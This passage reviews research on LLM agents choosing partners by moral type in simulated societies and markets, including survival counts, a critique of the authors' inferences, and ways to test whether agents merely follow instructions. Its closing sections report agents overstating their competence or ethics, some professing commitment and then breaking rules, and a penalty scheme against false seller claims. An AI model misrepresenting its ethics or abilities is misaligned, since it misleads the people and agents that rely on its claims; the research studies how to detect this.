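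Agents saw recent events and details such as each other's health and age. In three of the four settings, they also saw everyone's moral type. In the fourth, they had to infer it from behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues observed that agents judged others partly by how they treated third parties. The agents' opinions were therefore more like an ethical image than those in most of the other experiments, where agents mainly learn how a partner behaves in the game.

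The main model was GPT-5-mini. The table shows in how many runs each type still had living members after 80 steps.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food, types visible | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk, types visible | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

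Reciprocal agents are the ones that choose partners by their ethics. Zhou and colleagues explain that these agents did well when food was scarce because they shared fairly with each other and excluded free riders. When agents had less time to talk, the reciprocal ones could use the visible labels to find cooperative partners without long negotiations. Kin-focused agents did badly then because they waited for explicit offers before joining a hunt.

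Universal agents survived in every run with hidden types. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a "cost of moral judgment". Working out whom to trust takes time, and reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents avoided this problem by helping everyone, and other agents rarely misread them.

This explanation is plausible, but the counts give it little support. Universal agents survived in four of the eight runs with plentiful food and visible types, and in all four runs with hidden types. If hiding the types had no effect, a difference at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 14% of the time. If misjudgements were hurting reciprocal agents, their survival rate should have fallen when types were hidden, but it rose from two runs in eight to two in four. Zhou and colleagues also say that universal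 agents lead in the setting with less time to talk, but reciprocal agents survived in more of those runs than universal agents did.

Selfish agents survived in only four of the 20 runs, but with plentiful food they survived as often as reciprocal agents, so the claim that selfishness is strongly disfavoured in every setting is also too strong. Zhou and colleagues repeated only the plentiful-food setting with other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, and kin-focused agents again survived most often.

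The agents mostly acted according to their assigned moral types. GPT-5 correctly guessed each agent's type from its behaviour 89% of the time. This was partly because the agents' design included memory, planning and a step in which each agent checked its plan against its moral type. With a simpler design that left these out, GPT-5 was right only 67% of the time. A developer who wants an agent to follow its principles may therefore need to build in such checks.

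### Morals and performance together

None of these experiments lets an agent choose between candidates whose ethics and performance vary separately. Wang and colleagues held capability constant but varied personality, not ethics. Zhou and colleagues showed or hid moral types but did not also vary the agents' abilities. Their simulation has a separate setting for physical ability, which can change an agent's chance of winning a fight from 10% to 90%, so they could test whether reciprocal agents prefer a strong selfish hunter or a weak cooperative one.

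Lerman and Dover separated the two kinds of information in *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), but the candidates were humans. Models read about people with high or low competence, benevolence and integrity, then decided, for example, how much money to lend them or how many hours of babysitting to give them. In most situations, more competence and more integrity each led to better offers. The models usually gave weight to benevolence too, while people relied more on the other two qualities. But some models treated benevolence as a disadvantage in the loan and donation tasks.

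A simulated market would be a good place to run the same test with agents as candidates. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents acting for customers search for businesses, question them, negotiate and buy. The researchers designed it to measure economic welfare and vulnerability to manipulation, not moral judgement, but the software is open source, so someone could add businesses whose records of service and ethical conduct vary independently and see which ones the customers' agents choose.

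### Repeating the expected answer

An agent may choose a like-minded partner because its instructions suggest that it should. Sakamoto and colleagues told each agent which value to treat as extremely important, and the model's training data probably included the psychological theory that similar people trust each other. The model could therefore have produced the expected ratings by acting out its assigned role. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that each agent's behaviour follows from its assigned type, and claim only that the survival of the types was unplanned.

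Researchers can try to rule out simple obedience as the reason agents cooperate by giving them the opposite instructions. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), every agent ran on DeepSeek-V3 and was told in its prompt that it had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise its own utility. This method doesn't work for moral partner choice, because an agent needs a moral theory before it can choose partners by one.

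An invented rule would be a better test than a familiar moral theory of whether an agent applies its ethics when choosing partners. A researcher could tell an agent that trading on Tuesdays is wrong and give it dated trading records from several candidates, without mentioning partners or trust. The model could not have read about how people with this rule choose friends, so if it avoided candidates with many Tuesday trades, even when they offered better service, it would be applying the rule to their conduct. Comparing the results with those for a familiar theory would show how much the agent's choices depend on patterns it has read about.

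Wang and colleagues' agents did not reproduce the human preference for similar partners, which is some evidence against simple imitation. Still, the reasons the agents gave often echoed the descriptions. For example, a host choosing someone for "disciplined, procedure-driven" work would naturally pick a candidate that "prefers clear structure".

### Candidates that call themselves ethical

If agents choose partners by reading descriptions, candidates have a reason to describe themselves as ethical. Suppose half the candidates are ethical and all of them say so, but so do 90% of the others. Hearing the claim raises the probability that a candidate is ethical only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose ethical candidates make conforming trades 80% of the time and the others 50% of the time. A candidate with nine conforming trades out of ten then has about a 96% probability of being ethical. An agent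 should therefore give much more weight to a modest trading record than to a candidate's confident claim to be ethical.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) points out that agents can overstate their competence by honestly reporting a mistaken view of themselves. The same may happen with ethics, so the agents that professed near-perfect commitment and then broke their rules may not have intended to deceive anyone. Screening out dishonest candidates would not exclude agents that are honestly mistaken about themselves.

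In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yu (2026) proposes penalizing sellers for false claims. When complaints about a seller exceed a normal level, the seller loses reputation and sales. The penalty is larger for sellers with a good reputation, because buyers check their claims less carefully. The system then prompts the seller's language model to reflect on the loss, and the model removes claims it cannot support. Only sellers whose reputation has fallen receive this prompt, so the improvement does not come just from a general reminder to be honest.

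This could work for claims that customers can check, such as how quickly a broker fills orders. It would do less to stop a broker from falsely claiming to avoid coal, since customers' complaints rarely reveal harm to outsiders.
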